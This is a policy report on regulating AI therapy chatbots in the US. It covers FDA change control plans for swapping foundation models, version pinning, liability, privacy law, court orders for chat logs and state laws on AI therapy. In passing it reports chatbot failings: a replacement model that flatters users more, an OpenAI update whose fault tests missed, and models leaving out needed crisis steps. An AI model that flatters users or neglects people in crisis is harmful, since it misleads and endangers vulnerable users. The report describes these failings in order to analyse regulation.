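Retiring a model can upset people too. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers within days because so many users objected. Some had grown attached to the older model's manner. Therabot's users bonded strongly with it, so patients in the middle of treatment could react similarly to a model change, even if the new model was safer by every measure.

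### How a change control plan works

Normally, the maker of a cleared device has to file a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker can document smaller changes in its own records. This process works for a product that changes every few years, but it would be slow for software that its maker wants to improve every month.

Congress created an alternative in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If the FDA authorizes a change control plan along with a device, the company can later make the changes in the plan without a new submission. Under the agency's final guidance, the plan has three parts:

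- **A description of the changes.** The company lists a limited number of specific modifications and explains how each would affect the device.
- **A test protocol.** For each change, the company sets out the data it will use, the tests it will run, the scores the device must reach and how it will release the update.
- **An impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including how the changes might interact, and explains how the tests control those risks.

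The changes have to keep the device within its intended use. The law also lets the FDA require the company to notify people if the device does not work as intended under the plan. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* stresses that the company has to make each update exactly as planned. If the new version fails a test, the company cannot lower the passing score and release it anyway.

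Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) advises companies to start planning for changes during product design, because they must submit the plan with their first application. The maker of a therapy chatbot would therefore have to predict which changes it will want before it has any paying patients.

The FDA has not said which changes to a therapy chatbot a plan could cover, so the last column below is a judgment based on the guidance.

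| Change | Who starts it | Would it fit a plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Make the crisis filter more sensitive, within set limits | Chatbot's maker | Yes, because the maker can define the range and the tests |
| Switch to a named backup model | Chatbot's maker | Probably, if the maker has already tested it |
| Move to whichever newer model scores best | Chatbot's maker, often because the old model is retiring | Doubtful, because the new model may not exist yet |
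| Unannounced change to the rented model | Model's owner | No, because the maker cannot test it first |
| Treat anxiety disorders as well as depression | Chatbot's maker | No, because the intended use changes |

### Replacing the model in a depression chatbot

Suppose the maker of an authorized depression chatbot learns that the chatbot's foundation model will be retired in six months. The maker's plan allows it to "replace the model with a newer one of equal or better performance".

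The description of the change is already too vague because it doesn't identify the new model, so the FDA cannot know how that model differs from the old one. According to Hall Render, the agency recognizes that changes to generative products may be hard to specify fully in advance. The new model might handle crises better but flatter users more, or follow the company's instructions so differently that someone has to rewrite them. The plan would then have to cover the new instructions too.

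The test protocol is more promising, at least for safety. Suppose the old model missed 10 of 1,000 scripted crises, and the company wants to rule out the new model's miss rate being more than half a percentage point higher. If the two models are equally good, the company would need about 6,200 independent crisis conversations with each to have an 80 percent chance of ruling that out. Software can simulate the patients, so the company could run the conversations in days, though writing that many different scenarios would take much longer.

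Showing that the new model treats depression as well as the old one is far harder. The imagined chatbot from the model card above lowered depression scores by 1.1 points more than a control app in a trial of 720 adults. To show that the new model keeps at least half of that benefit, the company would need about 1,200 patients on each model. That is more than three times as many patients as in the trial that led to authorization, and the old model would probably be retired before the new trial finished.

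The FDA could reasonably be stricter about safety than about benefit when a chatbot's underlying model changes. Models differed widely in the simulated safety tests, whereas the ChatMind and Limbic Care trials found no clear difference in benefit between the products they compared. Those trials are too few to prove that the model doesn't affect recovery, but they make it easier to defend requiring large crisis tests before a switch and tracking patients' symptoms afterward, starting with a small group.

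The impact assessment has to list the risks of a model nobody has seen yet, so the company would mostly be guessing. In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI tested its update and still missed the fault because none of its tests checked for it. A chatbot company that wrote its protocol two years before switching models could easily make the same mistake.

The scripted design that might suit a 510(k) would also make a plan easier to write, because a new model would have fewer ways to do harm. The company could name a second model in its application and test both from the start. It could then switch to the second if the first was retired, but this would help only until the second was retired too.

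### Contracts, fixed versions and repeated tests

In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how a product's maker should detect and respond to changes the model's owner makes. Covington reports that the FDA mentions contractual arrangements and technical controls as possible mechanisms. The agency also asks which changes a company could document in its own quality system and which would need authorization first.

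Companies can start with their contracts, where Hall Render suggests they look at audit rights, notice of updates, service commitments, incident response and contingency planning. Device makers are already expected to do part of this. The international quality standard that the FDA now applies calls for a written agreement, where applicable, that a supplier will give notice before a change that affects whether its product meets the buyer's requirements. Such agreements are routine for a company that buys plastic tubing, but a start-up that rents a model from OpenAI or Google has much less bargaining power and may have to accept the same terms as everyone else.

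The main technical control is pinning, which means locking an application to a specific, tested version of the model. FINOS's *Model Version Drift*, written for the financial industry, warns that an update to a rented model can unpredictably change systems built around the old one, and it recommends pinning. A therapy chatbot should almost certainly do this, because otherwise patients would be using an untested product.

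Pinning has drawbacks, however. The chatbot keeps the old model's faults, and newer models have mostly been safer in simulated crises. The model's owner may also run its own filters around the model, and a change to those could alter the replies even if the model version stays the same. A company could avoid both the owner's updates and its deadlines by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, but it would then have to find and fix the model's faults itself.

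Repeated tests help check whether the model's owner is keeping its promises. Innolitics has asked the FDA whether nightly tests would be enough to catch a cloud company that changed its model without notice. The discussion paper puts the wider question to the whole industry. Nightly tests would probably catch a large change in crisis responses, but a subtle increase in flattery could take longer to detect, especially since a model's replies already vary from night to night.

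The company also needs a plan for when a test fails. It could return to an earlier version if the model's owner still offers it, switch to a backup model, or turn off free conversation and leave only scripted exercises. Shutting down the chatbot would be simplest, but it could endanger a patient who relies on it.

### A confidential file on the model

The FDA's other idea is a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File. A model's owner would give the agency confidential information about the model, and companies that build devices on it could refer to the file in their applications. In an interview with MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the file to an arrangement for drugs. The maker of a gel capsule may not want drug companies to know its recipe, but the FDA needs the recipe to assess a drug that uses the capsule.

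According to Hall Render, a file could include:

- the model's architecture and the sources of its training data
- supported uses, known limitations and ways it tends to fail
- results on health-related tests, including results for different groups of people
- safety features, commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available

FDA reviewers could read the file and use it for every product built on the same model, which would avoid repeated work. The chatbot's maker could cite the file only with the owner's permission and might not see its contents. Patients and researchers would not see them, so the file would not replace a public model card. It would not authorize the model for any medical use. Each maker would still have to prove that its own device is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

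A file could help the FDA decide whether a change control plan is realistic. For example, it might show that the owner has promised a year's notice before retiring a version, which would give a maker time for proper tests. But a maker that cannot read the file cannot use it to learn of model changes, so the maker would still need the promise of notice in its own contract. The owner would also have to update the file with each new version to keep it current.

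The FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose", as quoted by Innolitics. Medical devices are probably a small part of their business, and the information they would disclose includes some of their most valuable secrets. A developer might also worry that listing health care among a model's supported uses would count as evidence of intended use.

Innolitics thinks model developers could use such disclosures to win customers, because a well-documented model would make it easier to get a device through review. That may persuade a smaller developer trying to stand out in health care, but it may matter less to the largest ones, which already have plenty of customers. The FDA could create a stronger incentive by asking chatbot makers for more testing when their model has no file, though the chatbot makers would bear the cost first.

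### Who should answer for a failure in the model?

Vaidya reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to take responsibility for these devices. But a therapy chatbot usually involves two such companies, one that sells the product and one that owns the model, and they may blame each other. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

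Industry comments put more emphasis on flexible rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and foundation model providers, wants requirements tied to how a product performs in its intended use. The device maker decides on that use, so this approach would leave it with most of the duties. CTA, the consumer technology industry's trade association, urged the FDA in a letter on generative AI to avoid burdensome mandates and to check first whether existing oversight covers problems such as model drift. It favors partnerships among the agency, developers and health care organizations to work out the oversight.

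The question has been open since the FDA's first advisory meeting on generative AI in November 2024, where panel members debated whether manufacturers or the health systems that use the devices should be accountable, according to RAPS. When a patient uses a chatbot alone at home, no health system is checking it, so only the two companies are left to hold accountable.

The discussion paper keeps the device maker responsible, for good reasons. The maker chose the model, wrote the instructions and told patients that the product would help them. It is also the company the FDA can most easily regulate, because a general-purpose model is probably not a medical device, and the agency's quality rules generally exempt companies that only make components.

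Makers could object that they would be responsible for a model they cannot inspect or control. That objection is fair when the model's owner changes a supposedly fixed version without notice, but much weaker when the maker chose a version that updates itself or did not test a replacement properly. The FDA could address part of the problem with special controls requiring any therapy chatbot to use a fixed version of the model, under a contract that guarantees notice of changes. Model owners would then have to offer those terms to keep therapy companies as customers. If the largest owners declined, makers would have to use smaller suppliers or run an open-weight model themselves.

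## Who protects what a user tells a chatbot?

No single US law protects what people tell a chatbot. A hospital that offers one must follow strict medical privacy rules, but those rules rarely bind the maker of a wellness app or a general-purpose chatbot. These companies mainly have to follow consumer protection law, a few state statutes and their own privacy policies. FDA authorization would do little to change this. When a chatbot runs on another company's model, both companies may hold a copy of the conversation.

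### What the FDA checks

Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, covers devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The maker has to show that the device is reasonably secure, submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after release, and list the device's software components. A therapy chatbot that counted as a device would almost certainly have to meet these requirements.

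The FDA's security requirements help keep intruders out, but they do not limit what a chatbot's maker does with the conversations. A company could pass the FDA's security review and still use patients' messages to train another product or target advertisements, if other laws allowed it.

### Which laws bind which companies

The best-known health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It binds health plans, clearinghouses that process health care transactions, and providers who bill insurers electronically, along with contractors that handle patient data for them. They may use the data without the patient's permission for treatment, payment and running their organizations, but they generally need written authorization to sell it or use it for marketing. HIPAA's protection depends on who holds the information, as Moen (2026) explains in *ai therapy apps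 and your privacy*. The law protects a remark about depression in a psychiatrist's records but usually not the same remark in an app.

Stanford privacy researcher Jen King described this gap in *Jen King's Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on Energy and Commerce*. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association (AMA), told Healthcare Brew that many users may not know about it.

HIPAA gives extra protection to the notes that therapists keep separate from the rest of a patient's record. A chatbot's transcripts would probably not qualify, because the definition covers notes that a mental health professional makes about a session.

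A separate set of federal rules, 42 CFR Part 2, binds federally assisted programs that treat addiction and many recipients of their records. These programs generally need the patient's written consent to share records, and nobody may use the records against the patient in court without consent or a special court order. Programs had to follow a revised version of the rules from 16 February 2026, which lets a patient consent once to the use and sharing of records for all future treatment, payment and health care operations. The rules don't protect what someone tells a general-purpose chatbot about using heroin.

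Most other companies fall under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which the FTC enforces. The act bans unfair or deceptive business practices but does not specify what a privacy policy must contain, so the clearest violation is to promise confidentiality and then share the data. A company that announces that it will use conversations for advertising has a better defense, although the FTC could still call the practice unfair.

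The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule requires some companies outside HIPAA to notify users, the FTC and sometimes the media if someone obtains users' identifiable health information without their authorization. Amendments that took effect on 29 July 2024 made clear that this includes unauthorized disclosures by the company itself. The company has at most 60 days to notify users, according to the FTC, and violations can bring civil penalties. But the FTC acknowledges in *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) that notification is the only duty the rule imposes. The rule does not stop a company from collecting conversations or training on them.

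Whether the rule covers a chatbot can depend on how many sources of information it can draw on. One of the FTC's examples is a website where people log in, enter their symptoms and receive possible diagnoses. The rule doesn't cover the site if the user is its only source of information, but it does if the site also collects the user's location. By the same reasoning, the rule would not cover a chatbot that takes in only typed messages, however intimate, but would cover one that can also read a sleep tracker. In practice, few apps are likely to fall outside the rule, because a product needs only the technical capacity to draw on a second source, and commenters warned the FTC that virtually every app has it.

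The product must also relate "more than tangentially" to health. A therapy chatbot clearly does, but it is uncertain whether a general-purpose chatbot does, and Moen found no FTC action that tested the question. A company that promotes health features would find it harder to argue it is exempt. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 and which can connect to a user's medical records, looks much more like a health record than an ordinary chat about a bad week does.

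Health apps are not exempt from the FTC's breach notification rule, although headlines such as ASHE's *FTC rescinds policy statement extending breach notification rule to apps, devices* could suggest otherwise. On 9 September 2026 the FTC withdrew a 2021 statement that had applied the older version of the rule to apps. The agency explains in its *Rescission of Policy Statement* that the 2024 amendments had superseded the statement, and those amendments remain in force.

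The amendments may not last, though. The FTC adopted them by three votes to two, and Andrew Ferguson, who became its chairman in January 2025, voted against them. He joined a dissent arguing that the majority had stretched the term "health care provider" to cover almost any company with a health-related app. A chatbot company could use that argument to challenge the rule in court.

States have gone further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, whose main provisions took effect in 2024, binds businesses of any size that operate in the state or target its residents, though it exempts data that HIPAA already protects. A company needs consent to collect or share health data unless doing so is necessary to provide the service the user asked for. Selling the data requires a separate signed authorization. Training a new model on someone's conversations would probably require consent too, since it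 isn't necessary to provide the support the user asked for, though a company might argue that improving its chatbot is part of the service.

Utah's 2025 law is narrower but deals directly with mental health chatbots. According to Moen, a supplier may not sell or share a Utah user's identifiable health information or anything the user types. The law makes exceptions for a health care provider the user agrees to, the user's health plan, and contractors that help run the service and follow HIPAA's rules.

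### The same message in four chatbots

Suppose a woman types "I've been saving up my pills". The protection she gets depends on which chatbot she is using.

| | Hospital's chatbot | Prescribed device | Wellness app | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main privacy rules | HIPAA | HIPAA if the maker works for the clinic or bills insurers; otherwise consumer law | FTC Act, usually the breach rule, state law | FTC Act, state law; breach rule untested |
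| Who may read it | Staff treating her; contractors who need it | Prescriber, if the maker reports to one; maker's safety staff | Staff and contractors, as the policy allows | Staff and reviewers, as the policy allows |
| Who may sell it | Nobody, without her written authorization | The same where HIPAA applies | The maker, within its promises and state limits | The company, within its promises and state limits |
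| Who may train on it | The hospital, to improve its own care; others once it no longer identifies her | Depends on the contract and on whether HIPAA applies | The maker, if its policy and state law allow | The company, depending on its policy and her settings |
| Can a court order its release? | Yes, under HIPAA's conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal privilege | Possible if it is part of licensed therapy | Uncertain | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

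HIPAA would not stop the hospital from helping her. Staff may warn people who can prevent a serious and imminent threat, including family members or the police. The hospital may also have to release the message under a court order, or under a subpoena if the party seeking it has tried to notify her or to get a court to restrict its use.

Of the four, the prescribed device is the one whose legal protection is hardest to predict, because a doctor's prescription does not by itself bring the maker under HIPAA. If the company sells access directly to patients for cash, consumer law may govern its copy of the conversation while HIPAA governs the summary in the doctor's file. The patient would have little reason to suspect that the two records are protected differently.

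Privilege is separate from privacy and lets a person keep certain communications out of court. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court recognized a federal privilege for confidential communications with licensed psychotherapists, including social workers. Chatbots have no license, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT about personal problems lack the legal protection of conversations with a therapist. A parent's messages to a chatbot could therefore become evidence in a custody dispute, even though the same words to a psychologist would not.

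Privilege would be easiest to argue for if a psychologist assigned a chatbot as part of treatment and reviewed the conversations. A court might treat the software like the therapist's assistant, but the question is largely untested, and state rules on privilege differ.

### BetterHelp, Cerebral and the cases since

The FTC has settled with two companies that provide mental health care online, BetterHelp and Cerebral. Neither case involved a chatbot, but both companies held the kind of information people now type into chatbots.

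According to the FTC, BetterHelp gave Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest its users' email addresses, IP addresses and answers to a health questionnaire, after promising to keep such data private. Healthcare Dive reports that the alleged sharing ran from 2013 to 2020. Under an order that became final in July 2023, BetterHelp had to pay $7.8 million for partial refunds and stop sharing health data for advertising. It also had to limit how long it keeps its own records and tell the recipients to delete the data, but it did not have to admit wrongdoing.

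In April 2024 the FTC accused Cerebral of giving LinkedIn, Snapchat, TikTok and others the names, prescriptions, medical histories and other sensitive information of nearly 3.2 million people. The company had also mailed postcards without envelopes to more than 6,000 patients, with wording that appeared to reveal their diagnoses. The settlement permanently bans Cerebral from using health information for most advertising. In its *Notice to Consumers*, Cerebral promises outside audits every two years for 20 years.

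Cerebral agreed to pay just over $7 million, but nearly $5.1 million of that went to refunds over its cancellation practices. The FTC suspended all but $2 million of a $10 million penalty because the company could not afford it. The $2 million, which also covered other alleged violations, comes to about 63 cents for each person whose data Cerebral allegedly shared.

Cerebral's data reached the technology companies through tracking pixels, small pieces of code that report what a visitor does on a web page. The Markup's *Cerebral to pay 7 million fine and limit health data use* (2024) describes a pixel that sent Meta people's answers to questions about their mental health, along with information that could identify them. A 2022 investigation found that 49 of 50 telehealth websites shared health data through such tools. A chatbot could leak sensitive information in the same way without sending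 a transcript, for example by reporting that a user opened an exercise called "coping with suicidal thoughts".

HIPAA and FTC rules can apply to the same company. TechTarget reports that Cerebral told the federal health department in 2023 that its tracking tools had caused a breach affecting more than 3.1 million people. The FTC also brought a similar case against Monument, an alcohol treatment service. The FTC's first case under the breach rule, in 2023, was against the discount drug service GoodRx, with a penalty of $1.5 million. The second was against the fertility app Premom, with a penalty of $100,000.

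In July 2026 the FTC, Utah and California sued Hims & Hers, a telehealth company that sells prescription drugs. They allege that it shared customer lists and website activity with Meta, Snap and others despite promising privacy. The plaintiffs want refunds, penalties, the company's profits from these practices and a permanent injunction (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah Sues Hims & Hers for Charging Consumers Without Consent*, 2026). No court has decided the case. Hims disputes the claims, calling them "an effort to generate headlines at our expense" (Perrone, *Telehealth companies keep exposing their customers' medical data. What should they do?*, 2026).

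The Hims lawsuit suggests that the FTC still cares about health data under its new leadership. The agency's announcement lists violations of the FTC Act and a law on online subscriptions, but not of the breach rule that Ferguson had opposed. Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026) describes a new priority, enforcing a law against data brokers passing sensitive information to countries such as China and Russia. The FTC had brought no case under that law by April.

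None of these cases tested how a company may use a chatbot conversation. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they use and share what people tell their chatbots. The agency had not published a report from that inquiry by late October 2026, according to Moen.

### What the privacy policies allow

Moen compared the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Replika. The companies offer controls such as temporary chats and ways to refuse the use of conversations for training, but they also store what users write for set periods. One company may train on conversations unless the user opts out, and another may do so if the user allows it. One lets human reviewers read some conversations.

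King and other Stanford researchers reached a harsher conclusion in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), which examined six large US developers. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The two accounts cover different companies and dates, and may also differ on what counts as permission. If a company shows users a training switch that is already on, that could be called either a choice or a default.

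Privacy policies are also weak evidence of how companies handle data. BetterHelp allegedly sent data to Facebook while promising users privacy. ACHI's *AI Therapy Chatbots Raise Privacy, Safety Concerns* notes that many therapy chatbots offer privacy assurances in their terms, even though HIPAA does not cover most of them.

Users seem to expect more protection than they have. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who had used general-purpose chatbots for mental health, in a 2025 study cited in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Grando and Solomonides, 2026), a briefing for the American Medical Informatics Association's policy summit. Participants mistook a chatbot's apparent empathy for accountability and believed that laws such as HIPAA protected their conversations. The sample is too small to show how common the mistake is, but it is easy to make when the software sounds trustworthy.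 *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) opens with lines from a chatbot playing a therapist, including "You can trust me". The report describes tests of five therapist characters on Character.AI and identifies risks to users' privacy and well-being, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026).

### Chat logs in court

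The most important rulings on chat logs so far come from a copyright case. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles, and they wanted to see how ChatGPT answers its users.

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have erased, including ones users had deleted. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. Until then, it also applied to conversations from companies that paid to use OpenAI's models, unless they had an agreement under which OpenAI stored nothing. A small therapy company could therefore have promised in good faith to delete its users' conversations and then been unable to do so.

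On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and in December she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected OpenAI's offer to search the conversations and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. Other conversations might also bear on OpenAI's defense that its copying was fair use.

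District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes three safeguards: the sample was far smaller than the tens of billions of logs available, identifying details were removed, and a protective order restricted how the parties could use the logs.

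These are serious protections, and lawyers looking for copied news articles have no reason to look for personal disclosures. But removing names works less well for conversations than for spreadsheets, because someone who describes her job, her town and her brother's accident may be recognizable to anyone who knows her. If only 1 in 10,000 conversations in the sample mentioned suicidal thoughts, there would be 2,000 such conversations. Once a company has removed enough identifying details to satisfy the law, HIPAA and the FTC's breach rule no longer apply to the text, so the company can also use it for training.

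### When safety requires someone to read

*The AI Therapy Crisis* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the AMA has urged Congress to require crisis detection in mental health chatbots and has warned that chatbots may breach users' privacy. These two aims conflict because a company can detect that a user is in danger only if software or a person examines what the user writes.

Having software screen conversations before clinicians read them reduces the intrusion on users' privacy but doesn't remove it. In the monitoring example given earlier, clinicians would read only about 1 percent of conversations, but 11 in 12 of those would be harmless. Many of the harmless ones would be among the most private, because the software looks for talk of despair and self-harm.

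Research on candor with computers, cited by Kuta and colleagues, suggests that some users could disclose less if a notice told them that people may read their messages. Suppose 1,000 users are in crisis, and 800 of them would tell a chatbot they believed to be private. The chatbot would give all 800 automated advice, such as the number of a crisis line. If the notice reduced the number who told the chatbot to 600, and the monitor caught 90 percent of them, staff could contact 540 people. But the 200 people who stayed silent because of the notice would not even get the automated advice.

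Monitoring would be worthwhile in this example if a call from a counselor helps much more than an automated message. It might not be if the call usually comes the next day. There is no good estimate of how many people would stay silent because of a notice, so companies are making this choice without one. A randomized trial of notices, like the one suggested earlier, could provide it.

People may also worry less about who reads their words than about what happens as a result. A user who would accept a text from a counselor might hide everything to avoid a visit from the police. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it might report threats against other people to the police but was not reporting cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. The next month it said that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, it would try to reach the user's parents and, if it could not, would contact the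 authorities when harm was imminent. Treating minors differently is defensible, but it depends on the company knowing how old its users are.

Secretly monitoring users is a poor solution. It could count as deception under the FTC Act if the company had implied that conversations were private, and users who found out would have good reason to distrust every chatbot. It would be better to tell users at sign-up what triggers a human review, show the reviewer only the relevant passage, and keep the safety team's records away from advertising and model training. Separating the records matters most, because a user might accept a nurse reading her message about pills but not the company using it to sell her something.

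### What users can do, and what might change

A person whose hospital misuses a chatbot conversation can complain to the federal health department, but HIPAA does not let patients sue. Anyone can report a company to the FTC, which chooses its cases and can take years. Its final order against BetterHelp came a decade after the alleged data sharing began. Washington State residents can sue, but they generally must show injury to their business or property, so embarrassment or distress alone may not be enough.

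Users can also opt out of having their chats used for training, use temporary chats and delete old conversations. These settings are worth using, but deletion cannot remove what a model has already learned, and a court can suspend deletion, as the 2025 order against OpenAI showed. The FTC has a stronger remedy for data used in training. In 2021, it made the photo app Everalbum destroy models built with users' pictures. It has not done this to a large chatbot company, for which losing a model would be far more expensive.

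Since November 2025, Apple has required app developers to get users' "explicit permission" before sharing their data with another company's AI. Healthcare Brew reports that the rule prompted Slingshot to add a privacy notice to Ash's sign-up process early in 2026. Apple acted faster than Congress, but its rule does not cover chatbots used in a web browser, and users who are upset may tap "allow" without reading the request.

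*US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a federal proposal to prohibit the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems. This would close a gap in protection outside states such as Washington and Utah. A ban on sales alone would not stop a company from training its own AI on the conversations, or a court from ordering the company to release them. Greene-Sanders lists broader options for Congress, including changes to existing privacy laws and limits on processing users' data to generate replies. Strict limits on processing could make a therapy chatbot less safe, since it might have to discard the record that a user mentioned a suicide attempt last month.

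Keeping less data would reduce most of these risks. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argues in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that companies that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with". He is probably right about ordinary conversations, but a family that believes a chatbot contributed to a death needs the transcript to prove it, and so does an FDA reviewer investigating a report of harm. A therapy chatbot could delete routine conversations after a few weeks and keep those with signs of danger for longer under tighter access, but the company would then hold the messages users least want anyone to see.

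## What do states, the Federal Trade Commission and the courts add?

State legislatures have moved faster than the FDA. By the summer of 2026, seven states had passed laws restricting AI therapy, and about a dozen required companion chatbots to direct suicidal users to help. The FTC can act against false health claims whether or not a chatbot is a medical device. Families and nine states are suing OpenAI, but the courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product or whether its replies are protected speech. None of this tests whether a chatbot is safe before people use it.

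### The first state laws

Five laws that states passed in 2025 established the main approaches to regulation. Illinois and Nevada restrict AI therapy, Utah regulates how companies run mental health chatbots, and New York and California regulate companion chatbots.

| Law | Products covered | Main duties | Main exemptions | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada AB 406 | AI programmed to give mental health care, or advertised as able to | Do not offer or advertise it | Self-help products that do not claim to be professional care; administrative tools | $15,000 per violation | July 2025 |
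| Illinois HB 1806 | Therapy offered to the public, including through AI | A licensed professional must conduct it | Religious counseling, peer support, self-help materials | $10,000 per violation | August 2025 |
| Utah HB 452 | Generative chatbots that a reasonable person would take for therapy | Disclose that it is AI; protect users' data; label advertisements | Scripted exercises such as guided meditation | $2,500 per violation | May 2025 |
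| New York's AI companion law | Chatbots that simulate an ongoing relationship | Detect suicidal users and refer them to help; give regular reminders that it is AI | Customer service and productivity tools | $15,000 per day | November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Chatbots able to meet a user's social needs | Publish and follow a crisis protocol; add safeguards for minors | Customer service bots, some game characters and voice assistants | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if greater | January 2026 |

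The Illinois law is the strictest about what clinicians may do. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* lets licensed professionals use AI to schedule appointments, keep records, find referrals and draft treatment plans that they then review and approve. It doesn't let them use AI to detect a client's emotions or take part in "therapeutic communication", which includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. If a session is recorded or transcribed, the client must agree in writing before AI can help with the notes.

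The act leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional, which probably exempts psychiatrists from its limits on using AI. But read literally, the act also bars them from offering therapy, which legislators almost certainly did not intend.

Unlike the others, California's law lets injured users sue. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns companies about statutory damages and class actions under the new companion chatbot laws. If 10,000 Californians could each show an injury from one violation, the company would owe at least $10 million. That might worry a company more than a fine from a small state agency.

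### The laws passed in 2026

Five more states restricted AI therapy in 2026, mostly by using their authority to license mental health professionals, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

| State | What the law restricts | Effective date |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | AI that delivers mental health services independently | 17 June 2026 |
| Tennessee | AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional | 1 July 2026 |
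| Maine | AI therapy without a licensed professional, treated as an unfair trade practice | 29 July 2026 |
| Colorado | AI therapy chatbots, and some uses of AI by therapists | 12 August 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Therapy not conducted by a licensed professional, and AI that makes its own treatment decisions | 1 January 2027 |

Tennessee's law is much narrower than the rest because a company can comply by changing what its chatbot calls itself. Colorado's law affects how treatment is provided. State representative Gretchen Rydin, who supports the law, told DHInsights (2026) that professionals can still use AI for administration but a licensed human must provide all psychotherapy.

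Companion chatbot laws spread faster. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with such laws by June, but names only eleven. Two of those, New York and California, had already acted in 2025. All the laws require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Georgia and Washington extend the protocol to self-harm related to eating disorders, while Connecticut and Rhode Island extend it to threats against other people.

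The laws also require reminders that the user is talking to AI, but on different schedules. Colorado and Iowa require one every three hours for all users. Idaho and Nebraska require the same, but only for minors. Washington requires one every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. A national company could comply with all of these by following the strictest schedule. Complying with the therapy laws is harder, because a product that is legal in Utah may be illegal in Nevada.

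### What the laws miss

The most obvious gap is the general-purpose chatbot that isn't presented as a therapist. Suppose a man in Chicago tells ChatGPT every night that his life feels pointless. Illinois defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, which is broad enough to include comforting him. But OpenAI could argue that it offers a general assistant rather than therapy services, and that the exemption for self-help materials applies. Its position would be stronger in Nevada, where the ban covers AI specifically programmed to provide mental health care.

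The companion laws might not help him either. MultiState notes that most of them exempt systems whose main purpose is not companionship, including virtual assistants. California's definition depends more on what a chatbot can do, so it may well cover ChatGPT.

Even where a crisis law applies, a company could have a good written protocol and a chatbot that often fails to follow it. The laws MultiState describes require reasonable efforts to refer users to services such as the 988 crisis line, a much looser standard than a limit on how many crises a chatbot may miss. In the *DistressBench* tests, even the best model sometimes left out a needed step after recognizing a risk.

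Shumate et al. (2025) reviewed state legislation on AI in mental health. They describe it as fragmented and uneven, and say this could leave patients unprotected and clinicians overburdened.

### What the laws may prevent

The Illinois law could also block supervised use of chatbots, the kind of use with the best evidence. Therabot's results, for example, came from a supervised trial. A psychologist in Illinois who offered patients a similar chatbot and read every conversation would probably break the law, because the software would be communicating therapeutically with clients. The same patients could still use an unsupervised general-purpose chatbot at home.

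The ban may also conflict with the FDA's TEMPO pilot, which includes Limbic's voice agent. The pilot requires supervision by a clinician, but this would not satisfy Illinois if the clinician were a psychologist or social worker. The act also has no exemption for research, so a university might hesitate to run the trials that the FDA would want.

Supporters of the bans can reply that states stop unlicensed people from practicing therapy without waiting for proof of harm, and should treat chatbots the same way. This argument is strong against a chatbot that claims to replace a therapist, but weaker when a licensed clinician has chosen the chatbot, monitors it and remains responsible for the patient. A law could permit that arrangement with conditions, such as a limit on how many patients one clinician may supervise.

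### How companies have responded

Some companies withdrew from states that had passed bans. Slingshot stopped offering Ash to people in Illinois and told them that the law had banned apps like its own while leaving general chatbots alone. Other companies changed how they described their products. Earkick changed its chatbot's description from an "empathetic AI counselor" to a "chatbot for self care". The new description may keep it within the self-help exemption, but it gives users little indication of whether the software has changed. Earkick's chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, told Newsday that millions of people use these tools and "they're not going back".

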